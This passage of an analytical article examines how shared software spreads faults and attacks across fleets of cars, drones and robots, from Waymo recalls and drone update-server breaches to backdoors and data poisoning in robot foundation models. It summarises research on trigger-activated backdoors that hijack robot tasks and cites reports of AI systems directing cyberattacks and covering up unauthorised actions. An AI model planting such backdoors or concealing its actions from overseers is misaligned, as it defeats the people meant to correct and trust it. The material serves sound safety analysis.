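The channel that spread Waymo's school-bus fault also delivers repairs effectively. An update can correct every car in the fleet, whereas a human driver who learns to avoid a hazard improves only their own driving. Waymo's 2025 recall over collisions with chains and gates covered 1,212 cars, which had been in 16 such collisions, none causing injuries, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo began installing the corrected release on November 7, 2024 and had it in every car by December 26, more than four months before it filed the recall in May 2025.

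Installation was quick, but the earliest of the collisions dates from December 2022, so Waymo's cars had the weakness for about two years before a release largely removed it.

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. The company says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). A separate study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco,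 *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

Nobody knows how much of this comes from fleet-wide updates, but it is hard to imagine a company improving thousands of cars this much without them. The record is an imperfect guide to future performance. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the recorded miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The record also averages over separate crashes, so it is of little help in estimating the chance that one release makes thousands of cars fail in the same week.

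### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows that a shared fault can last for weeks even when updates install quickly. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and between June 16 and 29 it updated all 3,871 affected cars, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Cars that run the same software would be expected to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones. In an earlier example, two Waymo cars hit the same towed truck.

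The update didn't stop the incidents, and eight more occurred in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo sent out another update on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

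*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In the collision that prompted it, a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo had already finished installing a fix for this fault on November 6. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and still had no fix at the end of November, seven months after the first incidents in Phoenix. Waymo knows of no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

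The school-bus correction may not have worked either. Schools in Austin reported five more violations in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company deployed its fix.

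Each time, Waymo could act quickly only by restricting what its cars did. After cars had trouble with flooded roads, it tightened their weather limits and changed their maps. Every affected car had these restrictions by April 20, 2026, while engineers were still developing the remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Keeping cars off freeways is likewise far easier than teaching them to recognise every arrangement of cones. An operator that can withdraw a whole fleet from a dangerous situation overnight has a safety advantage over one that can't, even if it doesn't yet know how to solve the problem.

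### Stopped machines and machines that kept running

| Case | Shared component | Trigger | Machines | Recovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep hybrids, 2025 | Telematics software | Bad update | 24,238 cars | Stopgap in about a week | Lost power while driving, no known crashes |
| Airbus A320 family, 2025 | Flight-control software | Solar radiation | About 6,000 aircraft needed the fix | Nearly complete within days | 15 reported injuries on one flight |
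| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Driving software | Bad update, then a stopped school bus | 3,067 cars | Two months, and the fix is in doubt | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Waymo in the blackout, 2025 | Remote staff and the rule for asking them | Power cut | Not public | Not public; Waymo paused service | Blocked streets, reports of obstructed emergency vehicles |
| Baidu in Wuhan, 2026 | Not public, possibly a network service | Not public | More than 100 cars | Gradual restart by the second day | Passengers stuck for hours, apparent minor collisions |
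| Vivid Sydney, 2026 | Radio environment and, presumably, the landing rule | Radio change, by the festival's account | 89 of about 1,000 drones | None, shows cancelled | 89 drones lost |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Driving software | Closed lanes | 4,488 cars recalled | No fix by November 30 | No known collisions or injuries |

The Jeeps lost power, the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan stood still, and some of Sydney's drones began to land. Except for the Jeeps, the machines seem to have stopped or landed because designers had programmed them to do so in uncertain situations. That rule is sensible for one car or drone, but it works badly when it stops a hundred cars on the same streets at once, and an engineer who tests one vehicle at a time won't see this problem. All of these stoppages were tiny compared with the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows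 computers.

The JetBlue aircraft, the cars that passed school buses and the cars in closed freeway lanes kept running but acted wrongly, which made these faults harder to notice. In Wuhan, police were getting calls within minutes, but Waymo took more than five weeks after the first known school-bus violation to decide to send out a correction, because most encounters with school buses presumably went well and the pattern only emerged from the rate of violations. The list above probably understates this type of failure, since a slightly higher rate of bad decisions is less likely to make the news than a street full of stopped cars.

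The machines kept their original goals despite these faults. The cars that drove past school buses were still taking passengers to their destinations, and the aircraft's autopilot stayed engaged while the nose dropped. The faults also caused harm a few machines at a time, as with the chains and gates.

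## Attacks through update servers and robot firmware

In late October 2026, the drone maker Quantum Systems, based near Munich, discovered that intruders had put malware on its update server for QBase. QBase is the ground control software for Vector, a reconnaissance drone that the German military, the Bundeswehr, flies under the name Falke. The attackers had disguised the malware as an ordinary update, according to WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026). The Bundeswehr responded by grounding all its Quantum Systems drones.

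The attack became public on November 12, when Der Spiegel and the Financial Times reported it. Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026) dates the grounding to October, some weeks earlier. According to Antipov's *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026), Quantum Systems told Reuters on November 13 that the German drones were flying again and that no other customer had stopped using its drones. Nobody has published the exact dates, but the grounding can't have lasted much more than three weeks. The company missed a military exercise during that time.

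In its statement, the company blamed "hostile actors" and said that its teams had contained the threat together with the authorities. It also said that its drones posed no risk to users and operators. That assurance describes the situation after containment and leaves open how much risk there was while the file was on the server.

Germany's military counterintelligence service (MAD), domestic intelligence service (BfV) and information security office (BSI) are investigating the cyberattack on Quantum Systems. Bamberg's prosecutor general has also opened a criminal investigation against persons unknown, according to *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026). The company believes attackers target firms like itself because they support Ukraine, according to InternetUA's *Виробник дронів для України Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки* (2026). It has more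 than 200 employees there and three joint ventures. The BfV had warned in July of a growing danger of sabotage and espionage against German arms makers. None of this identifies the attacker, and the company hasn't disclosed how the intruders got in.

### How far the QBase malware got

WinFuture reports that the malicious update reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, but was noticed during a check and so did not reach the drones. In *L'aggiornamento che non doveva arrivare*, Fadda (2026) writes that the staff who received it became suspicious because they weren't expecting an update.

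The attackers certainly broke into the company and delivered their file, but there is no public evidence that it did anything afterwards. It is unclear whether any customer installed it on a ground control computer. Fadda and Antipov both say the number of installations is unknown, and Fadda adds that the file may never have run on a working system. Antipov found no confirmed infection of a drone's onboard systems, and no reports of infected ground stations in other countries or at civilian customers.

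It would help to know whether the file had a valid signature, since an intruder who controls only the distribution server normally can't produce one. The reports also don't make clear where the attackers inserted the malware. Antipov writes that they placed an infected file on the distribution server, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman İHA üreticisi Quantum Systems'e siber saldırı* reports, citing Der Spiegel, that they put malware into an update prepared for QBase. If Fadda is right that people rather than software raised the alarm, the customers were somewhat lucky, because an attacker who waited for the next scheduled release might have aroused no suspicion.

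It is also unclear whether malware in QBase could have commanded a drone. Some reports describe QBase only as mission-planning software, but Antipov writes that operators also use it to control flights and process the collected data. If so, QBase can presumably send a drone to the wrong place, and malware running inside it might be able to as well. But the drone could have its own limits on where it flies, or require a confirmation that the malware couldn't fake. The company hasn't published what the malware was designed to do, and the malware may not have targeted the drones.

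Spying would have been a plausible aim. A reconnaissance drone's flight plans show which places an army is interested in, and the ground computer may also hold the drone's pictures and the operator's position. An attacker could collect this without altering the drone's firmware, and would have good reason to keep the drones flying normally.

The company supplies armed forces in Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, and Ukrainian forces also use its drones. A version called QBase 3D works with the Trinity Pro, a land-surveying drone. Several armies therefore shared one server, possibly with civilian surveyors, although the reports don't establish that every version used it.

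### SolarWinds and a valid signature

The best-known attack on an update channel took place in 2020 at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose program Orion monitors computer networks. Intruders had entered the company's network in 2019 and later put malware on the server that builds Orion. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the malware waited until the server began to compile Orion, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor (a hidden way in), and then put the original back. SolarWinds' developers could therefore read the source code and see nothing wrong. The company signed the compromised program with its genuine key, so it passed every customer's signature check.

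SolarWinds distributed the affected releases from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. All of these customers were exposed to the attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, but the attackers pursued only the few that interested them. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of the customers with the backdoor.

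The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation. The attackers used it for spying, so Orion kept working. Nobody noticed the backdoor until December 2020, about nine months after the first affected release. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found it while investigating an unfamiliar phone that someone had registered to an employee's account.

Orion ran on office networks, but attackers could use the same method against the build servers of car and drone makers, or to alter an AI model before its developer signs the package. Someone who steals only a signing key still has to find a way to deliver the malicious file, whereas SolarWinds signed and delivered the file for the intruders.

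### Viasat and a genuine command

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers began to disable modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that belongs to the American company Viasat and provides internet access in Europe. According to Viasat, they got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that staff use to manage the modems. They didn't need to forge an update, because from there they could send genuine management commands to many modems at once. These commands overwrote important data in the modems' memory.

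Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connection. Among them was the German wind turbine maker Enercon, which lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines, though they kept running automatically. The United States, Britain and the European Union later attributed the attack to Russia.

Repair was slow because the modems could no longer connect to the satellite to download a fix. Viasat instead shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to its distributors. Waymo could correct its driving software over the air because its cars still had a working connection and installer, which an attacker who wants a long outage would disable first.

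Signed updates wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Operators of large fleets need a way to send commands to many machines, for example to restart them or to make them pull over, as Waymo did during the San Francisco blackout. Those commands can be as dangerous as new firmware. Some operators protect their firmware with offline keys and several approvals but let one employee's account send a command to the whole fleet, so an attacker will target that account instead of the firmware.

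The attack also hit only one consumer-oriented part of the KA-SAT network, and Viasat reported that it didn't affect the aircraft and government customers that the company served directly.

### Robots that could infect each other

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw was in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. All the robots used the same built-in secret to decide whom to trust, and the service didn't properly check the data it then received, so someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of the robot's computer.

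Anyone who extracted the secret from one robot could use it on all of them, which isn't possible with the public key stored in a car.

Makris told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them automatically. The attack could then spread without Unitree's servers or an internet connection. He also warned that an attacker could secretly collect data and block new firmware, which would keep the owner from installing a fix. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, and there are no confirmed reports that anyone has used the flaw to attack a fleet. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

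How far such an infection spreads depends on how often robots meet. Let R be the average number of other robots that each infected robot infects. If R is below 1, the infection dies out, and one infected robot leads on average to this many in total, including itself:

Expected number infected = 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each infected robot infects R others on average, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average total of 2 robots when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the infection can keep spreading until there are no robots left to infect. R would be close to zero in private homes, where robots rarely come within Bluetooth range of each other. In a warehouse with 50 robots of the same make, one infected robot could reach all the others within a day. A robot that travels between sites for repairs or rental could carry the infection to the next warehouse.

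Drones may have a similar weakness. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks about MAVLink, the message format many drones use to communicate with their control stations. Aleks proposes infecting one drone and using it to attack the other drones or the control station, which already trust it to some extent. An attack on the control station would travel in the opposite direction to the QBase attack, from a drone to the computer that commands it. An enemy who captured a single drone might be able to try this.

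### Two drone firmware services

Russian soldiers use many civilian drones from the Chinese maker DJI, and a group of Russian developers supplies modified firmware for them under the name "1001". In July 2025 the developers announced that attackers had broken into the servers that distribute it. False messages appeared on the terminals that soldiers use to install the firmware, and the service went down. The developers advised users to disconnect the terminals, but said that the attackers hadn't altered the firmware and that drones already running it were safe. Nearly everything known about the attack comes from these announcements, and the developers had an interest in reassuring their users. If their account is accurate, the attack mainly prevented soldiers from preparing new drones.

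CubePilot, an Australian company, makes autopilots for drones used in surveying, agriculture, rescue work and defence. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, an attacker took over the settings of the company's internet domain, which tell other computers where to find its servers. The attacker could then intercept visitors' traffic and obtain the certificates that websites use to prove they are genuine. A customer who typed the correct address might have downloaded a file from the attacker without seeing a warning.

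CubePilot regained control the same day but told customers not to install any firmware they had downloaded on July 24 or 25 until it had finished its checks. Five days after the attack, it was still examining its published firmware and had taken its customer portal, forum and documentation offline. Hollingworth reports in *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’* that the company's chief executive, Philip Rowse, asked customers not to log in to any of its services.

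A signature check on the autopilot would have protected customers even if they had received a fake download from the website. Many of CubePilot's autopilots run ArduPilot, where this check is optional. Without it, customers have to rely on the website, whose security depends on a password at the company that manages the domain.

Attackers can also try to get into the supply chain by posing as a company in it. 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) reports that the hacking group GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones since February 2026 to get into Ukrainian defence networks.

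### What the attackers did with their access

| Case | Entry point | Reach | Effect on machines | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build server | Up to 18,000 customers installed the backdoor, about 100 suffered further intrusion | Spied on | A customer investigated its own break-in after nine months |
| Viasat, 2022 | Management network | Tens of thousands of modems | Stopped | Customers lost their connection |
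| "1001" firmware, 2025 | Distribution servers | Installation terminals, number not public | Installation stopped, drones unaffected by the developers' account | False messages on the terminals |
| Unitree, 2025 | Bluetooth setup service | Four robot models | None known, but full control was possible | Researchers disclosed the flaw |
| CubePilot, 2026 | Internet domain | Visitors and downloads on July 24 and 25 | None known | Not public |
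| Quantum Systems, 2026 | Update server, first entry not public | Servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers | None known, but the Bundeswehr grounded its drones | An unexpected update aroused suspicion |

None of these attackers is known to have redirected a machine. Attackers can make machines malfunction physically, as Stuxnet did with Iranian centrifuges, but its developers needed detailed knowledge of one particular plant. In the two cases with the largest confirmed reach, the attackers spied on their victims or stopped the victims' equipment. Both require much less knowledge of a machine than redirecting it does; an attacker can erase a modem's memory, for example, without understanding radio signals.

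Quiet attacks are probably more common than the public record suggests. Viasat's customers noticed within hours that their modems had stopped working, but the SolarWinds backdoor stayed hidden for months before it was discovered at a cybersecurity company. According to Fadda, the Financial Times describes the attack on Quantum Systems as one of the few publicly known successful attacks on a Western defence supplier. Arms makers rarely disclose breaches, so an attacker with access to a drone's ground control software could well be collecting flight plans without anyone having reported it.

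The entry points also have little in common. Offline signing keys would have helped against a fake CubePilot download and perhaps against the QBase file, but not against the attacks on the SolarWinds build server, Viasat's management commands or Unitree's Bluetooth service. An operator who protects only the update server leaves several other routes to the same machines open.

### Grounding a fleet by suspicion

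The Bundeswehr lost the use of its drones without any evidence that the attackers had controlled one. Its decision was probably reasonable. Suppose p is the probability that a fleet is compromised, L the loss if a compromised fleet keeps operating, and C the cost of grounding it until someone has checked. If grounding prevents the loss completely, it is worthwhile when

pL > C, or p > C/L

If flying a compromised fleet would do 100 times as much harm as grounding it, a commander should ground the fleet as soon as the probability of compromise exceeds 1%. An attacker who wants the fleet grounded then only has to make a compromise look slightly plausible, which takes far less work than building malware that can fly a drone.

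The threshold differs between armies. In peacetime, grounding a reconnaissance drone may mean little more than a missed exercise, so C is small. For soldiers under attack, losing their view of the enemy can be deadly, so they may sensibly keep flying at a risk that the Bundeswehr wouldn't accept. This might explain why no other customer stopped flying, although they may also have had better information or never received the file.

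A two-week grounding removes about 4% of a year's flying time. That loss would hardly matter if it were spread over the year, but an attacker can choose the two weeks and might pick the start of an offensive. The attacker can also keep raising false alarms, and six a year would remove 84 days, or 23% of the flying time. An operator who gets tired of false alarms and keeps flying is exposed to a real attack.

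Suspicion can also extend beyond the component that caused it. The reports name only QBase, but the Bundeswehr grounded all of the company's drones. In the SolarWinds case, the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies on December 13, 2020 to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion, even if they had found no intruder. The agencies lost one of their network monitoring tools when they needed to search their networks.

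The maker of a drone controls its updates and could misuse them without having to break in. In November 2026, Federalna reported that Germany had banned commercially available Chinese drones from its military bases because of security risks. Such a ban may be wise given the maker's control over updates, but it takes working machines out of service because of what someone might do.

How much an alarm disrupts a fleet depends largely on how quickly the operator can establish which machines are clean. CubePilot could tell customers that firmware from before July 24 was safe, so most drones that used its autopilots could presumably keep flying. If Quantum Systems had been able to show within hours which ground computers had received the file and that every drone still had its approved firmware, the Bundeswehr might have needed to isolate only those computers. To show this, an operator needs a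 trustworthy record of what each machine has installed, stored where an intruder on the update server can't change it.

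## One AI model in many machines

A trustworthy record of what each machine has installed can show that a whole fleet is running the approved software, but not whether that software is flawed. Flaws are particularly hard to find in AI models, because a model can have billions of weights, learned in training, that nobody can check line by line the way they can check an installer. Many new robots also share most of their weights with other robots, including robots of a different shape that belong to other companies.

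### From camera image to movement

A robot foundation model is a large AI model trained on varied data and adapted to control many kinds of robot. Many are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion weights that researchers often use for experiments, works in a loop:

1. A vision encoder turns the camera image into lists of numbers.
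2. A language model, which originally learned from text, combines these numbers with the instruction, for example to put a bowl on a plate.
3. The model puts out an action, and the robot carries it out.
4. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

Each action of a robot arm consists of seven numbers, according to *BadVLA* (2025), a study of attacks on these models. Three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how it turns, and the last opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA is built on a language model, which picks words from a fixed vocabulary, so it divides the range of each number into 256 steps and treats each step as a word. If the hand can move at most 2 cm forwards or backwards per action, one step is about 0.16 mm. Newer models such as π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, output continuous values instead.

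The developer trains the model on many demonstrations of a task, adjusting its weights until its actions resemble the demonstrated ones. Nobody writes a rule for gripping a bowl, so if the robot grips bowls badly, there is no line of code to correct. The developer has to train the model further, which may also change how it handles cups.

### One set of weights, several bodies

A humanoid and a robot arm have different joints, so they can't use the same motor commands. Some models, such as Octo and CrossFormer, therefore have separate input and output parts for each type of robot. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) reports that UniVLA chooses actions in a common form and then translates them for each platform. Even two identical arms can respond differently to the same command if their controllers have different settings. The model in that paper therefore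 receives a short history of commanded and achieved movements, from which it infers how its current robot responds.

Developers commonly train a base model on data from many robots and then fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on data from the robot that will use it (*CrossSafe*, 2026). *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning changed the vision and language parts of a model 100 to 1,000 times less than the small parts that handle the robot's own position and movements. Two companies that fine-tune the same base model for different robots therefore still share nearly all of it, including most of its flaws.

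Several systems from 2026 work this way. Xiaomi (2026) trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of hand movements, recorded without a robot in more than 1,700 settings. It then adapted the model with robot data that included over 7,200 hours in real homes. Anyone can download the finished model. A separate vision-language model wrote the descriptions for the hand-movement recordings, so a systematic mistake in them could affect every robot that uses Xiaomi-Robotics-1. *OmniAct* (2026) generated one million different robot bodies in simulation and trained a single model on all of them.

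Better performance is another reason for developers to share weights. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026) describes a model adapted to three quite different robot platforms. A version trained on several tasks together completed 91.67% of its trials, compared with 86.67% for separate models fine-tuned for one task each. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one walking controller for 12 humanoids reached about 85% of the score of controllers built for a single humanoid. After fine-tuning on each body, it scored about 10% higher than those single-humanoid controllers. A company that trains every robot separately to avoid shared flaws may therefore end up with worse robots.

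The same flaw can do much more harm in one body than in another because, as *CrossSafe* points out, whether an action is safe depends on the body performing it. If a model swings an arm too far, a small tabletop robot may knock over a cup, while a humanoid could injure someone.

### Weights on the machine and models in the cloud

If the weights are stored on the machine, a new model arrives through the update channel like any other software. The machine can check the model's signature, and an operator can tell from the hash which version each machine has. The machine also keeps working without a connection.

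Other robots send their camera images to a server and get actions back. In October 2026, the startup Dream Labs opened its model Dream-1 to the public as such a service, from 3 dollars per hour. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports that the model can control many two-armed robots that were not in its training data, without fine-tuning, and shows it working on 27 of them in simulation. Testers in Paris, Jakarta, Shenzhen and other cities connected their own robots. The company published selected recordings, which give little evidence of how often the model fails but do show robots from many makers depending on one model on a server.

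A provider can change a model that runs on its servers for every machine without sending an update. The sample program from Dream Labs requests the model by a name without a version number. If a provider assigns new weights to that kind of name, every connected robot behaves differently from its next request onward. Waymo's fleet-wide update in June 2026 took 13 days, whereas a change on a server can reach thousands of robots in seconds. A provider can withdraw a bad model just as quickly.

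Uptane and secure boot check files that arrive on the machine, so they don't protect against a bad change to a model on the provider's server. A robot can confirm that an answer came from that server, but it normally can't check which weights produced it. Some processors can sign a statement of what they have loaded, and a robot could reject answers that come without one. Otherwise, the customer has to trust the provider. The provider, or an intruder on its servers, could also give one customer's robots different answers from everyone else's and leave no trace on the robots.

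A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in the 0.2 seconds that a slow reply from a cloud model might take, so braking and steering have to stay on board, but planning can happen elsewhere. In a test in California that TechSpot describes, the American startup Scout AI used a model with more than 100 billion weights to plan a drone strike on an unarmed truck. Models with about 10 billion weights on the ground vehicle and the drones carried out the plan and gave commands to the steering and flight software. An error in the large model could send every machine to the wrong place even if all the onboard models worked perfectly.

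### Two cars and one towed truck

A flaw can enter the weights through ordinary training error, poisoned data or training that gives the model the wrong aims. Training error is surely the most common cause. The clearest example of a fleet making the same mistake twice occurred in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

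Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup after wrongly predicting its movement. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the error occurred because the pickup persistently pointed in a different direction from the truck towing it. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. Waymo installed a correction between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, on about 444 cars according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024). The company has replaced this software many times since.

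If two unrelated drivers each have a one in 1,000 chance of misjudging such a truck, both will hit it once in a million encounters. Two cars with the same software and nearly the same view will both hit it about once in 1,000. The two Waymo cars can't have received exactly the same images, so the mistake must have persisted despite small differences in angle and distance. Waymo didn't say how many of its cars passed the pickup safely. It also didn't say whether the error was in a neural network's weights or in ordinary code, but the two cars' mistakes would be correlated in either case.

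Identical weights produce identical failures only when the inputs are similar. If a model fails at 5% of tasks and 1,000 robots are each doing something different, about 50 will fail, with a standard deviation of about 7. If all 1,000 receive the same unfamiliar kind of package one morning, the number of failures could be close to zero or close to 1,000. A test score averaged over varied tasks doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

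An average over robot bodies can mislead in the same way. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) describes one flight controller trained for drones of many shapes and given a physical description of each drone. It succeeded in 85% of cases with six-rotor drones and 80% with four-rotor drones. A version without the description succeeded in 38% and 58%. Failures were more common with designs that even a controller built for that one design flew less accurately. An operator whose drones all have one of these difficult shapes might therefore see most of the fleet fail, despite the overall score of 85%.

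### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can influence a model's training can plant a backdoor that leaves the model working normally until a particular trigger appears. The trigger can be as ordinary as a mug on the table. *BadVLA* tested such backdoors in versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. The models completed 93% to 100% of their tasks when the trigger was absent, about as many as models without a backdoor, but only 0% to 5% when it was in view.

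A robot with this backdoor stops doing useful work, but it doesn't carry out a specific action for the attacker. Other early backdoors were similarly crude. One made the robot open its gripper whenever the trigger appeared. *AttackVLA* (2025) describes the attacks known at the time as mostly causing failures or fixed behaviours.

Many robot companies would fine-tune a downloaded model before using it, which might remove a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues tested this by poisoning base models and then fine-tuning them on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would. They measured the result by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one. With P for the success rate of the poisoned model at its normal task, and C for that of the clean one:

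Attack success = (1 − P with trigger / C with trigger) × (P without trigger / C without trigger)

On LIBERO's spatial tasks, this gives (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%. The average after fine-tuning was 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot arm. The backdoor survived because it was in the vision and language parts that fine-tuning barely changes. The measure only records whether the robot fails at its normal task, so even 100% wouldn't mean the robot had done what the attacker wanted.

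By the same measure, the BadVLA backdoor dropped to 38.8% in simulation and 36.6% on the real arm, although *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor is robust to fine-tuning. The two papers may have fine-tuned differently, and Zhou and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older attack is weak. Either way, fine-tuning on clean data doesn't reliably remove backdoors.

In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* that they had trained four models, including OpenVLA and π0.5, on data in which 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned. When a trigger was present, the robots carried out a complete task of the attacker's choice, such as picking up and placing a cup instead of the bowl they had been told to move. The attack worked in 78.2% of trials on average, with lower success on long tasks (64% to 71%) than on the other three groups of tasks (74% to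 87%). It also worked on real robots.

The table shows results for OpenVLA-type models on LIBERO's spatial tasks.

| Experiment | Normal task, no trigger | Normal task, with trigger | Attacker's task, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, mug as trigger | 95.0% | 0.0% | Not part of the attack |
| The same attack after clean fine-tuning, measured by Zhou and colleagues | 92.4% | 54.0% | Not part of the attack |
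| Zhou and colleagues' attack after clean fine-tuning | 95.6% | 2.0% | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues, 1% of demonstrations poisoned | 95.2% | Not reported | 86.4% |

Attackers normally need detailed knowledge of a machine to redirect it, as Stuxnet's developers did. A robot foundation model is already trained to reach, grasp and carry, so an attacker only has to connect one of those skills to a trigger.

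The 1% figure makes the attack by Huang and colleagues look easier than it is, because their attacker also controls the training process and designs the trigger object. Two older methods, which only mix poisoned demonstrations into normal training, reached the attacker's goal in 13% and 15.5% of trials at the same poisoning rate. Someone who can slip a few recordings into a shared dataset but can't control the training would probably get results closer to those.

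An attacker may need only a fixed number of poisoned documents to corrupt a model, rather than a fixed share of its training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training text included a few poisoned documents that made the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 were enough for every size of model, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text.

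Nobody has shown that robot models behave the same way. If they did, 250 poisoned one-minute recordings might be enough even in a dataset as large as Xiaomi's, where they would make up about 0.004% of the total. Producing gibberish is much simpler than completing a handling task. In smaller experiments, the study also tested backdoors that made a model switch languages or comply with harmful requests, but none that involved controlling a robot.

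A backdoor triggered by an unusual object affects one robot at a time, because someone has to put the object in front of each one. A backdoor becomes a danger to the whole fleet if its trigger can reach all the machines at once, for instance as a phrase in an instruction the operator sends to every robot.

### Aims that nobody intended

No operator has reported a fleet whose AI model pursued its own aims, so almost all evidence on misalignment comes from language models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considered most language models at the time fairly well aligned and worried mainly about future ones. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's Claude and other AI systems have since directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions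 they weren't allowed to take.

An unwanted trait can also pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. In another test, a model trained only on filtered numbers from a misaligned model gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from a normal model.

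This is relevant to robots because developers often make a model small enough to run on a machine by training it on a larger model's output. Inspecting the training data might not reveal an inherited trait. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different weights. Xiaomi's automatic descriptions, for example, should therefore carry little risk unless the model that wrote them started from the same weights as the robot model.

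Lindsey writes that alignment training, which developers use to make models behave well, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A language model that refuses to help hurt someone in a conversation may not have learned anything that applies when it controls a robot arm. People who test it only in conversation could easily miss this.

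Some training carries over to unfamiliar situations. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude's alignment improved after training on documents about its constitution (the company's statement of how it should behave and why) and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, although neither resembled the tests. Demonstrations of good behaviour alone were often insufficient, and teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective. Robot models learn their movements mainly from demonstrations, so they may need something more to act well in situations that nobody demonstrated. It is still an open question how to teach principles to a model that outputs only joint movements.

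### Why signing does not catch misalignment

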